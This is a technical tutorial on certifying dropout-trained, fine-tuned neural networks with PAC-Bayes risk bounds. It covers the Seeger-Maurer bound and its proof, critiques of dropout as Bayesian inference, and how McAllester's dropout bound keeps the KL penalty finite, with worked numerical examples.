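# Certifying networks fine-tuned under dropout-like noise with PAC-Bayes bounds and data-dependent priors

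## What a PAC-Bayes certificate promises

PAC-Bayes theory is a branch of statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a predictor learned from examples will do on new ones. Its theorems combine a randomised predictor's error on a sample with a measure of how far training moved that predictor from a starting point chosen in advance. Anyone with the data can compute both quantities, and together they give an upper limit on the predictor's error on new data that holds with a stated probability. This limit is called a risk certificate, or just a certificate. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term that goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. "Bayes" refers to the theory's use of probability distributions over predictors, which Bayesian statistics also uses, but for a different purpose.

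Suppose a company wants a network to sort photographs of machine parts into sound and defective. It takes a network that someone else trained on a large, general collection of images and fine-tunes it, which means training it further, on 10,000 labelled photographs the company has collected. During fine-tuning, the engineers use dropout, a common guard against overfitting, where a network fits its training examples much better than it fits anything else. On each pass through the network, dropout sets every unit (or, in a variant, every weight) to zero at random with a fixed probability ρ, called the drop rate. A customer now wants a guaranteed upper bound on the share of new photographs that the network will get wrong.

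### Error on the sample and error on new data

A loss function scores each prediction between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The *true risk* R(w) of a network with weights w is its average loss over the distribution of photographs, which nobody knows. The *empirical risk* r(w) is its average loss over the m labelled examples. To link the two, the theory assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from one distribution, and that new photographs come from that same distribution. Ten pictures of the same part violate independence, and a new factory with different lighting changes the distribution.

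The standard bounds also require a bounded loss, so they do not cover cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which can grow without limit on a confidently wrong prediction. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (McAllester, 2013) caps such losses at a threshold. Engineers can also train on cross-entropy and then certify the error rate, since the certificate need not use the training loss.

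For a single network chosen before anyone saw the sample, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, gives R(w) ≤ r(w) + √(ln(1/δ)/2m) with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the extra term is about 1.2 percentage points. The inequality does not apply to the fine-tuned network, because the engineers picked its weights for doing well on those same 10,000 photographs.

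If the network were chosen from M candidates listed in advance, we could fix this by applying the inequality to each candidate and adding up the chances of failure. This is the union bound, and it replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ). Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, considers a case with 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, where the best classifier has an empirical risk of 0.26 and the upper bound on its true risk is 0.322. But a network with real-valued weights has infinitely many possible settings, so ln M is infinite. Alquier presents PAC-Bayes bounds as a generalisation of the union bound to sets of any size. The guarantee then applies to a distribution over networks rather than to a single network.

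### A network with random weights

We call that distribution Q. The Gibbs classifier, also called the stochastic or randomised classifier, classifies each photograph by drawing a new weight vector from Q and running the network with those weights. Its true error, the *Gibbs risk* R(Q), is the average of R(w) over weights drawn from Q. Its empirical error, r(Q), is the average of r(w) over the same distribution.

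A network running with dropout on is already a randomised predictor, because every random pattern of zeros amounts to a draw of weights. But most deployed networks run with dropout off, which makes them different predictors. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata et al., 2020) lists two other ways to predict from the same distribution Q over weights, using its mean weights or averaging the outputs of all its networks, but uses the randomised predictor by default because the bound covers it. This is a limitation when predictions must be reproducible. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (Bastian, Leblanc et al., 2026) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where a patient needs one consistent answer and a fresh random draw could change it.

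### The bound

Let P be a distribution over weights that does not depend on the m examples, and pick a δ between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of those examples, the following holds for all distributions Q at once:

kl(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q,P) + ln(2√m/δ)] / m

P is called the *prior* and Q the *posterior*. The m examples are the certification sample. If the prior used none of the company's labels, all 10,000 photographs can be in this sample, including those the engineers trained on.

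KL(Q,P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights drawn from Q. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm equivalent of bits. It is zero when Q and P coincide and positive otherwise. If P spreads its probability evenly over M networks and Q puts all of its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln M, the same term that appears in the union bound. If P and Q are Gaussians with the same width σ in every direction, and training moved the centre by a distance d, the divergence is d²/(2σ²), so it grows as the weights move further and shrinks as the noise widens. The divergence is infinite whenever Q gives positive probability to a set of weights to which P gives none, which can happen with dropout noise because it sets some weights to exactly zero.

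The second term, ln(2√m/δ), increases with the required confidence, 1 − δ, but is usually small. With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it is 8.3 nats, or 0.0008 after division by m.

On the left stands the *binary kl*, the KL divergence between two coin flips:

kl(r, q) = r ln(r/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − q))

Here r is the empirical Gibbs risk, which is known, q is a candidate value for the true Gibbs risk, and K is the right-hand side of the bound. The binary kl is zero at q = r and increases as q rises above r. The certificate is the largest q for which kl(r, q) is at most K, which García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) write as kl⁻¹(r, K) in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*. No formula gives this value, but a computer can find it by repeatedly halving an interval. In an example from *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015), with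 a divergence of 5 nats, 1,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and an empirical Gibbs risk of 0.30, the true Gibbs risk lies between about 0.233 and 0.373, and the certificate is the upper end.

Many papers use a simpler bound, R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √(K/2), which follows from Pinsker's inequality, kl(r, q) ≥ 2(q − r)², and needs no inversion. In the example just given, this raises the ceiling only slightly, from 0.373 to roughly 0.377. The gap is much larger at low error. If r(Q) = 0 and K = 0.01, the exact inversion gives a ceiling of 1%, and the square-root version gives 7%. Fine-tuned networks are often in this low-error range because they fit their training examples almost perfectly, so there is little reason to report the looser number for them.

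The theorem reached this form in several steps. Shawe-Taylor and Williamson began this line of work with *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (1997). A year later, in *Some PAC-Bayesian theorems*, McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds for finite or countable sets of predictors, and he then extended them to general sets. Langford and Seeger introduced the version with the binary kl in 2001. Maurer introduced the term ln(2√m/δ) in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2013), which other authors cite as a 2004 paper. The earlier bound had ln(2m/δ) in the numerator and m − 1 in the denominator. Maurer concedes that the gain is "not spectacular", but with 10,000 examples it lowers the failure probability for the same ceiling from 1 in 100 to below 1 in 10,000. Catoni developed a separate family of bounds, with an adjustable parameter in place of the binary kl, in preprints and then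 in the monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007). The Seeger–Maurer form remains standard, and Bastian and colleagues state it unchanged in 2026.

### Why it holds

The proof is short and shows where each assumption is used. For a weight vector w, let φ(w) = m · kl(r(w), R(w)), which is large when the error of w on the sample is far from its true error.

1. **Change of measure.** For any Q and P, the average of φ under Q is at most KL(Q,P) + ln E_P[e^φ], where E_P denotes the average over weights drawn from P. To see this, write φ as ln(e^φ) and multiply and divide by Q(w)/P(w) inside the logarithm. One piece averages to KL(Q,P). Jensen's inequality (the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average) takes care of the other. Because the binary kl is convex, m · kl(r(Q), R(Q)) is no larger than the average of φ under Q, so the same limit applies to it.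 Q now appears on the right only through the divergence.

2. **An exponential moment.** Fix one w and average e^φ(w) over all the samples that might have turned up. Maurer proved that the result is at most 2√m, whatever the true risk of w. The argument replaces each loss with a coin flip of the same mean, which can only raise the average. The number of errors then follows a binomial distribution, and when one writes out the sum R(w) cancels, leaving an expression in m alone. *This is where the proof needs i.i.d. data.* The limit of 2√m holds for each w separately, so it also holds on average over weights drawn from P, provided that one may swap the order of the two averages and take the one over samples first. *The swap needs a prior fixed before the sample.* If P changed with the sample, there would be no single P to average over last.

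3. **Markov's inequality.** A non-negative quantity whose average is at most 2√m exceeds 2√m/δ with probability at most δ. So for all but a fraction δ of samples, ln E_P[e^φ] is at most ln(2√m/δ). Put this into step 1, divide by m, and the bound follows.

Maurer identifies Markov's inequality as the loosest step. The √m in the second step is of the right order because the exponential moment is at least √m for error losses, so a proof along these lines cannot remove it.

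Breaking either assumption can produce an impressive but meaningless number. Suppose the engineers fine-tune until the network classifies all 10,000 photographs correctly, then centre P on the finished weights, with very little noise, and set Q equal to P. The divergence is zero and the empirical risk is close to zero, so the formula returns a ceiling of about 0.08%, even though the network might be wrong on a third of new photographs. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) calls a prior that satisfies the condition "data-free", but P may still come from data, as long as they are not in the certification sample or a more elaborate theorem accounts for the overlap. The independence assumption would fail if the 10,000 photographs were really 1,000 photographs with ten copies of each. They would provide only 1,000 examples' worth of evidence, so entering m = 10,000 would divide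 the penalty by a number ten times too large.

### What "for all Q" allows

Steps 2 and 3 don't involve Q. Whether a sample is lucky depends only on P and the distribution of photographs, and on a lucky sample the inequality holds for every Q simultaneously. How the engineers choose Q therefore doesn't affect the certificate's validity. Without any correction, they can use gradient descent with dropout, stop early, tune the learning rate on the certification sample, or repeat the whole procedure fifty times and keep the best result. They can even train by minimising the bound itself, as Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues do. Training affects only the *size* of the certificate, through r(Q) and KL(Q,P).

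Unlike the posterior, the prior P must be chosen before drawing the sample used to compute the bound. Engineers who want to try k different priors and report the best result must list them beforehand and split δ equally among them, which adds ln k to the numerator. This loosens the bound only slightly when k is small. The same rule applies to any setting that forms part of the prior, such as the drop rate in McAllester's dropout bound.

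This also explains why "prior" and "posterior" are slightly unfortunate names. In Bayesian inference, the prior expresses beliefs about how the data arise, and Bayes' rule then determines the posterior. If the model is wrong, the conclusions may be wrong too. In PAC-Bayes, as McAllester points out, the learner's preference among predictors need not be related to how nature generates examples. P is a reference point, and Q is whatever distribution the engineers end up with. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues note that asking whether Q approximates the "true" posterior makes no sense, because in general there is none. The certificate still holds if P is badly chosen, but the divergence is large and the bound is therefore high.

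The probability 1 − δ refers to the draw of the sample. If the company repeated the entire exercise many times with fresh photographs, the ceiling would fall below the true Gibbs risk in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions. The calculation doesn't show whether this particular sample is one of those. The ceiling limits the average error over photographs and draws of weights, and δ is not the chance that the network misclassifies a given photograph.

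### Vacuous bounds

A valid bound can still be worthless. It is usually called *vacuous* if its ceiling on the error exceeds 1 or is no lower than the error of random guessing, which is 0.5 for two equally common classes. Exact inversion never gives a ceiling above 1, so for certificates computed that way, the relevant comparison is with random guessing.

A naive PAC-Bayes bound for a neural network should be expected to be vacuous. Alquier considers a small network that sorts greyscale images of 100 × 100 pixels into two classes. It has 100 hidden units, and every weight is either −1 or +1, so there are 2^1,000,100 possible networks. With 10,000 examples, a uniform prior and no errors on the sample, the square-root bound on the error rate is about 5.9 (Alquier prints 13.58, apparently an arithmetic error), although an error rate cannot exceed 1. With a million examples, the bound would be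 0.59, still above the 0.5 error rate expected from random guessing.

If the randomised machine-parts network makes no errors on the 10,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, a 5% ceiling on its error rate requires KL(Q,P) to stay below about 505 nats. With Gaussian noise of equal width σ in P and Q, fine-tuning may then move the weight vector by a total distance of roughly 32σ, or about 0.03σ per weight if the movement is spread evenly over a million weights.

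## Dropout as a distribution over weights

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a distribution Q over weights. The engineers who fine-tuned the machine-parts network did not choose Q explicitly. However, the drop rate they set and the weights they trained by gradient descent determine Q, and we can write it down exactly.

### From random zeros to Q

Take a layer whose trained weight matrix is M. Column j of M holds the weights that carry the output of unit j into the layer. Setting that unit's output to zero has the same effect as multiplying column j by zero, so a pass with dropout uses the random matrix

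W = M · diag(z₁, …, z_K)

Here K is the number of units that feed the layer. Each z_j is 0 with probability ρ and 1 with probability 1 − ρ, independently of the others.

With three units and a drop rate of 0.1, Q assigns positive probability to eight matrices. The intact matrix M has probability 0.729, and each matrix with exactly one column zeroed has probability 0.081. With 1,000 units, the intact matrix has probability below 10⁻⁴⁵, so in practice Q never produces the network with dropout switched off.

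The exact form of Q for a real network depends on how the code implements dropout. Many implementations divide the surviving weights by 1 − ρ during training to keep the average size of the signal constant, so the nonzero columns of W come from M/(1 − ρ). Biases usually get no noise, and neither do layers without dropout, so for them Q puts all its probability on a single value. Software typically draws a new mask (a set of zeros and ones) for each example. This matches the Gibbs classifier, although sharing one mask across a batch would leave the expected error unchanged.

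### Units, single weights and Gaussian noise

When dropout removes a unit, it sets all the weights in that unit's column to zero. A variant, drop-connect, draws a separate zero or one for each weight. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, dropping units gives 2^1,000 possible matrices and drop-connect gives 2^1,000,000, so Q has finite support in both cases.

One can also multiply the weights by Gaussian noise with mean 1 and variance v = ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the drop rate. A zero-or-one dropout mask divided by 1 − ρ has the same mean and variance. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (Kingma, Salimans and Welling, 2015) studies the Gaussian version. The standard deviation of a noisy weight is about a third of the weight's size at a drop rate of 0.1 and equal to its size at 0.5.

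Gaussian noise again comes in two forms. If each unit gets one random number, that number multiplies every weight in the unit's column, so the column can only move along a line through the origin. If each weight gets its own number, Q is a Gaussian with independent coordinates, in which a weight with trained value θ has mean θ and variance vθ². Q then spreads over the whole weight space, except that weights that are exactly zero stay at zero. The two forms can differ in whether KL(Q,P) is finite, although people often treat them as interchangeable in training.

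### The argument that dropout is Bayesian

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) gives the best-known interpretation of this distribution. It argues that training with dropout already performs approximate Bayesian inference, with no change to the network or the training procedure.

A neural network's exact Bayesian posterior is intractable to compute, so variational inference searches a family of manageable distributions for the one with the smallest KL divergence from that posterior. Gal and Ghahramani use the family of dropout distributions, with ρ fixed and M free to vary. Their model is a deep Gaussian process, a stack of random functions in which each feeds the next, but they note that the derivation also works for a Bayesian neural network, which is an ordinary network with a prior over its weights.

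Nobody can compute the divergence from an unknown posterior directly. But it differs only by a constant from the following quantity, which one can minimise instead:

−Σᵢ E_Q[ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)] + KL(Q,P)

Here p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the correct label of example i, and the sum runs over the n training examples. The first term is the negative expected log-likelihood, which is the total cross-entropy of the noisy network. Dropout training estimates it by drawing one mask per example and computing the loss.

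The KL term takes more work. The derivation is in the paper's appendix, which Gal and Ghahramani (2015) released under the same title, *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. The prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation 1/l for each weight. They first blur each point of Q into a narrow Gaussian, so that a column lies close to its trained value with probability 1 − ρ and close to zero with probability ρ. No exact formula exists for the divergence between such a mixture and a single Gaussian. If the columns are long and the blur is small, however, the two parts of the mixture hardly overlap, and the divergence is approximately a weighted sum of one divergence for each part. Only the part around the trained value depends on M, which gives

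KL(Q,P) ≈ (1 − ρ)(l²/2)‖M‖² + terms that do not depend on M

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Gradient descent on M ignores the remaining terms, so all that is left is a penalty on squared weights. This is *weight decay*, which engineers commonly use anyway. After division by n, the objective for a classifier is the average cross-entropy under dropout plus λ‖M‖², with λ = (1 − ρ)l²/(2n).

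We can solve this formula for l² to find the prior that the training settings imply. With 10,000 photographs, a drop rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, l² is about 2.2, so the prior has a standard deviation of about 0.67 for each weight. The prior is also centred on zero, which is an odd reference point for a fine-tuned network because its weights started at pre-trained values and may have moved only a short distance from them.

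### Prediction with dropout left on

The Bayesian reading also suggests a way to make predictions. *MC dropout* (for Monte Carlo) leaves dropout on, runs the same input through the network T times with fresh masks, averages the outputs, and uses their spread as a measure of the network's uncertainty. Averaging makes MC dropout a different predictor from the Gibbs classifier.

Gal and Ghahramani illustrated the benefit on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units, using drop rates of 0.1 or 0.2, and tested predictions well beyond the range of the data. With dropout off, the network predicted an implausible value at a distant point with high confidence. MC dropout also gave an implausible value there, but with a wide uncertainty band. On standard regression tasks, they reported that MC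 dropout had considerably better predictive log-likelihood and lower error than existing approximate methods.

They were more cautious about the size of the uncertainty. In the appendix, they called the dropout model "not calibrated" because its uncertainty can grow with the magnitude of the data and differ in scale between datasets. They suggested comparing an input's uncertainty with that of other inputs to the same model, rather than interpreting the raw number on its own.

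### The Gaussian version

Gal and Ghahramani's derivation needs weight decay. Kingma and colleagues asked which prior would turn Gaussian dropout *without* weight decay into variational inference. Without weight decay, training adjusts the weights only to fit the labels, so the prior P must make KL(Q,P) independent of the trained values θ.

They show that only the *log-uniform* prior has this property. This prior spreads the logarithm of a weight's absolute value evenly over the whole number line, so a weight is as likely to lie between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.1 and 1. Gaussian dropout noise is proportional to the size of the weight, so rescaling a weight rescales its noise by the same factor, and the divergence from this prior stays the same.

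The divergence still depends on the noise variance v, so one can learn v from the data along with the weights instead of fixing a drop rate in advance. Kingma and colleagues call this method *variational dropout* and report that it often produces better models.

They also found a way to train with independent noise on every weight that takes less computation. In the layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, drawing separate weights takes a million random numbers per example. But each output, before the nonlinearity, is a sum of independent Gaussians, so it is also Gaussian, and its mean and variance are easy to compute. Drawing the outputs directly takes 1,000 random numbers per example and gives less noisy gradients. For a fully connected layer, this doesn't change the Gibbs risk, which depends only on the distribution of the random draw for each example.

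### Is dropout really Bayesian?

The log-uniform prior is *improper*, meaning that its total mass is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution. Bayesians sometimes use improper priors because Bayes' rule can still give a proper posterior, but Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) proved in *Variational Bayesian dropout* that this generally fails here. The prior puts infinite mass on every interval around zero. If an ordinary network still gives the data positive likelihood when one of its weights is zero, multiplying the prior by the likelihood leaves infinite mass near zero. The posterior then does not exist, so Q cannot be an approximation to it.

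Cutting off the prior at very small and very large weights makes it proper, but the posterior then depends on the cut-offs. In Hron and colleagues' example, a logistic regression with one weight and one observation, the posterior mean can tend to zero, any positive number or infinity as the cut-offs move outwards, depending on how fast each one moves. For Bernoulli dropout, they object that the divergence from Gal and Ghahramani's Gaussian prior is undefined because Q puts all its probability on isolated points.

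Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, criticise how MC dropout approximates the posterior. They generated data from a regression model with ten known weights and fitted it with a separate mask on each weight. The resulting distribution consists of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 points, none of which is the true model, so the true model has probability zero. The divergence between the exact posterior and this approximation is infinite, compared with 0.8 to 4.3 for the Gaussian approximations they tried.

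The zero-probability test is harsh, since any single trained network also fails it, and a distribution can miss the exact truth and still predict well. Le Folgoc and colleagues' point about the shape of Q seems more serious. Q consists of the trained weight vector and copies of it with some coordinates set to zero. It therefore has many separate peaks even when the exact posterior has only one, and the positions of these peaks give little information about what the data leave uncertain. The user also picks the drop rate, usually for accuracy. They conclude that MC dropout in effect changes the model by adding a random on-off switch to each weight, and that it never updates the switches using the data and makes only a single best estimate of everything else.

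If the data do not control the noise, we might expect the uncertainty to be similar everywhere, and Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) observed this in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. They generated 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a known curve, leaving a gap in the middle of the range. They compared MC dropout with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled by a standard, computationally intensive method. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a drop rate of 0.15.

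The uncertainty of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network grew in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while that of MC dropout stayed almost constant across the whole range. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the data, MC dropout's uncertainty was again constant, even though the network's errors inside the hole were large. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starting points gave results more like those of the Bayesian methods, because the networks' predictions differed most where data were scarce. But training several networks uses up much of the compute that MC dropout saves.

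These are small regression problems, and smooth curves suit a Gaussian process well. Djupskås and colleagues say that more experiments are needed to reject the method fully. Their results also differ from the Mauna Loa example, where the uncertainty did grow away from the data, so the behaviour probably depends on the architecture and the task. Even so, a dropout network may not show high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, so this needs to be checked.

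### The practical defence

Defenders of dropout can argue that it is useful whether or not the theory behind it holds, and Hron and colleagues partly agree. They show that the variational objective for Gaussian noise is well behaved even when the Bayesian posterior does not exist. Its KL term depends only on the ratio of a weight's squared mean to its variance and shrinks as the noise grows relative to the weight. Engineers can therefore treat the KL term as an ordinary penalty added to the training loss and, without the Bayesian interpretation, scale it by whatever coefficient works best.

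Researchers who fine-tune language models still use MC dropout as a baseline. They typically train an adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights added to a frozen pre-trained model. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, compared several methods on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with about eight billion parameters. One of their measures is expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. The averages over their six in-distribution question-answering benchmarks are:

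| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adapter | 85.1% | 12.1% |
| MC dropout | 85.2% | 11.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 85.1% | 4.1% |

MC dropout improved calibration slightly and did not hurt accuracy. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly small gains over a standard adapter on the older Llama-2-7B. At least for adapters, these results support only a modest version of the practical defence of dropout. It does no harm, but newer methods give much better confidence estimates.

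The method that did best in the table is a form of dropout. An adapter of rank eight is a sum of eight rank-one components, and Zhang and colleagues multiply each component by a random zero or one. Unlike ordinary dropout, their method learns the probability of dropping each component from the data, under a KL penalty.

### What this means for a certificate

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for every Q, so dropout's failings as Bayesian inference cannot invalidate a certificate. Even if Le Folgoc and colleagues are right that dropout's peaks are an artefact and that the true model has probability zero under Q, the engineers can still estimate the noisy network's error on the certification sample, compute KL(Q,P) for a suitable prior, and obtain a valid upper bound on its error rate. Poor uncertainty estimates don't invalidate the bound either, because a certificate for the error rate depends on which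 labels the network gets wrong, not on its confidence.

One of the objections also applies to certificates, though for a different reason. The log-uniform prior cannot serve as P, regardless of the Bayesian posterior, because the proof averages over weights drawn from P, and it is impossible to draw from a distribution whose total probability is infinite.

The Bayesian reading gives no guarantee about the error on new photographs, even if all its assumptions about dropout are correct. The variational objective, with its sign reversed, is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, which measures only how well the model and prior together account for the labels already observed.

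The two objectives nevertheless look alike, and it helps to set them side by side:

| | Variational objective | PAC-Bayes certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the data | Total cross-entropy under Q, with no upper limit | Average bounded loss r(Q) on the certification sample |
| Penalty | KL(Q,P), added to the fit | KL(Q,P)/m, inside the inverted binary kl |
| Confidence term | None | ln(2√m/δ)/m |
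| Prior | Sometimes improper, often tuned on the same data | A proper distribution, independent of the certification sample |
| Limits | Log marginal likelihood of the training labels | Gibbs risk on new data, with probability at least 1 − δ |

The variational objective most closely resembles Catoni's family of bounds. When the adjustable parameter C is fixed, minimising Catoni's bound over Q is equivalent to minimising C·m·r(Q) + KL(Q,P), which has the same form. A network trained with a variational method can therefore be a good candidate for certification, but engineers have to compute the bound separately because the value of the training objective is not a certificate.

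The certificate must count every term of KL(Q,P), including those that training can ignore. Suppose the noisy machine-parts network gets 1% of 10,000 photographs wrong and KL(Q,P) is 400 nats. With δ = 0.05, the ceiling on its true error rate is about 6.8%. If the full divergence includes another 1,000 nats that do not depend on the trained weights, gradient descent would still find the same weights, but the ceiling would rise to about 16.5%. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation discards constants of this kind. They acknowledge that the divergence tends to infinity as the blur around each point shrinks to zero, and they stop the blur at 10⁻³³, roughly the precision of a very accurate computer number. That solves the problem for training, but it would add about 75 nats per weight to the divergence in a certificate.

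The penalty must also cover every weight that training changed. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the KL term covers only the eight random switches in each adapter and omits the adapter weights, which are trained but not random. This is a reasonable way to train a model, but using that KL term in a PAC-Bayes bound would treat the trained adapter weights as part of the prior P. The bound would then be valid only if those weights were learned from data outside the certification sample.

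## Choosing noise that keeps the penalty finite

To certify the machine-parts network, the engineers need a value for KL(Q,P), and with ordinary dropout the obvious prior makes it infinite. Suppose that one weight was 1.00 before fine-tuning and 1.01 afterwards, and that the drop rate is 0.1. The natural prior is the pre-trained network running with the same dropout. Under P, the weight is then 0 with probability 0.1 and 1.00 with probability 0.9. Under Q, it is 0 with probability 0.1 and 1.01 with probability 0.9. The divergence has one term for each value that Q can produce:

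KL(Q,P) = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0) = ∞

The upper bound on the error rate is then 1, however well the network does on the sample. A smaller move, even to 1.0000001, would not help, because KL divergence compares the probabilities that P and Q give to the same values and does not depend on the distance between values.

The value 1.01 violates *absolute continuity*, which requires P to give positive probability to every set of weights to which Q does. A Gaussian P does not fix this, because it gives probability zero to each individual value, including 0.

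### Gaussian noise can fail too

Hron and colleagues showed that the penalty is infinite for any method that multiplies all of a unit's outgoing weights by one shared random number, whether that number is Gaussian or only ever zero or one. Such noise moves the unit's weights only along a line, and a Gaussian prior gives that line probability zero.

Independent Gaussian noise on every weight avoids this. Gaussian dropout with noise variance v = 1/9 matches a drop rate of 0.1, and P can be the same noise around the pre-trained weights. In the example, P then has mean 1.00 and standard deviation 0.333, Q has mean 1.01 and standard deviation 0.337, and the divergence is about 0.00055 nats. A million weights that each moved by 1% of their size would add about 550 nats to the penalty, which is small enough for a useful bound with 10,000 photographs. However, the network must still classify well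 when every weight varies independently by a third of its size. A weight that starts at exactly zero also gets no noise under P, so the engineers would have to add some.

Hron and colleagues also examined Gal and Ghahramani's blur around each point of Q. They proved that, as the blur shrinks, the divergence splits into a constant that grows without limit and a finite remainder, which they call the quasi-KL divergence. This remainder cannot serve as a certificate's penalty because it leaves out the constant and can be negative.

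### Why the log-uniform prior gives no usable certificate

Kingma and colleagues' log-uniform prior is improper. To use it as P, one would have to cut it off at a smallest and a largest weight, and cut Q off at the same points so that P covers Q. Even then, the penalty would be far too large. With cut-offs at 10⁻⁸ and 100, and v = 1/9 as before, each weight adds about 3.4 nats, even if fine-tuning never moved it. A million weights add about 3.4 million nats, and the total grows as the cut-offs move outwards. Hayou, He and Dziugaite (2021) also conclude, in *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning*, that the log-uniform prior can yield only vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds.

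Liu, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior*, proposed a proper prior as a replacement. Each weight has a Gaussian prior centred on zero, whose variance has a uniform prior on an interval from a to b. Training sets each weight's prior variance to its best value, which is (1 + v)θ² for a trained weight θ. The remaining divergence is ½ ln(1 + 1/v), or 1.15 nats per weight in our example.

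This may be a good training objective, but it doesn't give a certificate. The variance depends on the fine-tuned weight, so the Gaussian is not a fixed prior. Liu and colleagues include a divergence for the choice of variance, which they give as the constant ln(b − a) and then drop. However, a continuous uniform distribution gives any single variance probability zero, so this divergence is infinite, and the penalty is infinite again.

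### McAllester's dropout bound

McAllester kept the penalty finite by still setting dropped weights to exactly zero and adding Gaussian noise to the weights that survive. P and Q use the same drop rate ρ, which the engineers must fix before they see the sample. McAllester used noise with standard deviation 1 and centred the prior P on zero. For a fine-tuned network, it makes more sense to centre P on the pre-trained weights and give the noise a smaller standard deviation σ.

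To draw a network from Q, first draw the pattern of zeros, then add independent noise to each kept weight. Drawing from P works in the same way, with the pre-trained weights in place of the fine-tuned ones. The divergence is the sum of two parts:

- The patterns of zeros have the same distribution under P and Q, so they contribute nothing.
- Given the pattern, a dropped weight is exactly 0 under both distributions and also contributes nothing. A kept weight is Gaussian with width σ under both, and its centre has moved by Δᵢ, so it contributes Δᵢ²/(2σ²).

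Each weight survives with probability 1 − ρ. Averaging over patterns and adding up the weights gives

KL(Q,P) = (1 − ρ)‖Δ‖²/(2σ²)

where ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes. With ρ = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, the weight that moved from 1.00 to 1.01 costs 0.9 × 0.0001/0.0002 = 0.45 nats. If P were centred on zero, as in McAllester's original bound, the same weight would cost about 4,590 nats.

The argument doesn't assume the zeros are independent, so the formula also holds when dropout removes whole units, provided that each surviving weight gets its own Gaussian noise. Every weight that fine-tuning changed needs this noise, including biases and weights in layers without dropout, for which the factor 1 − ρ becomes 1. Frozen weights need no noise and add nothing to the penalty.

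The penalty also depends on how the code scales the surviving weights. If it divides them by 1 − ρ and then adds noise of width σ, each change grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ), and the formula becomes ‖Δ‖²/(2(1 − ρ)σ²). The penalty in the example is then 0.56 nats, and a higher drop rate raises it. If the code adds the noise before dividing, the original formula holds.

The engineers can add the Gaussian noise after training because the bound holds for every Q. But the certificate then covers the network with both kinds of noise, so they must measure its error on the sample with both applied.

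### How much noise to use

More noise lowers the penalty and usually raises the error on the sample. Suppose that a million weights each moved by 0.0003, the certification sample has 10,000 photographs and δ = 0.05. If the noisy network's error on the sample were 1% in every case, the ceilings would be as follows (without rescaling of the surviving weights):

| Noise scale σ | Drop rate ρ | KL in nats | Ceiling on the error rate |
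|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 1,620 | 18.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 405 | 6.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 225 | 4.8% |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 101 | 3.2% |

Extra noise would raise the error on the sample above 1%, so it lowers the bound only if that increase is small enough. Starting from σ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, doubling σ lowers the bound as long as the error stays below about 3.5%. Raising the drop rate to 0.5 lowers it only if the error stays below about 2.2%, and a network fine-tuned at a drop rate of 0.1 was not trained to work with half its units missing. The noise scale is therefore the more promising setting to adjust.

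McAllester writes that the empirical error should be large when the drop rate is "very small", which looks like a slip for "very large". At a drop rate of 0, the bound reduces to the ordinary Gaussian one. As the rate approaches 1, the penalty goes to zero, but nearly all of the network is dropped.

P and Q can also have different widths. For a weight that is never dropped, with width σ_P under the prior and σ_Q under the posterior, the divergence is

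½[(σ_Q² + Δ²)/σ_P² − 1 − ln(σ_Q²/σ_P²)]

The width terms can be large. In *MAGDrop*, Safder and Kim (2025) put Gaussian noise on the 6,000 weights in the final layer of an image classifier. They trained the network on half of the CIFAR-10 training set, centred the prior on the result, and used the other half to train the final layer further and certify it. The posterior had a width of 0.01 and the prior a width of about 0.041. The divergence was about 8,625 nats, of which 5,620 came from the difference in widths.

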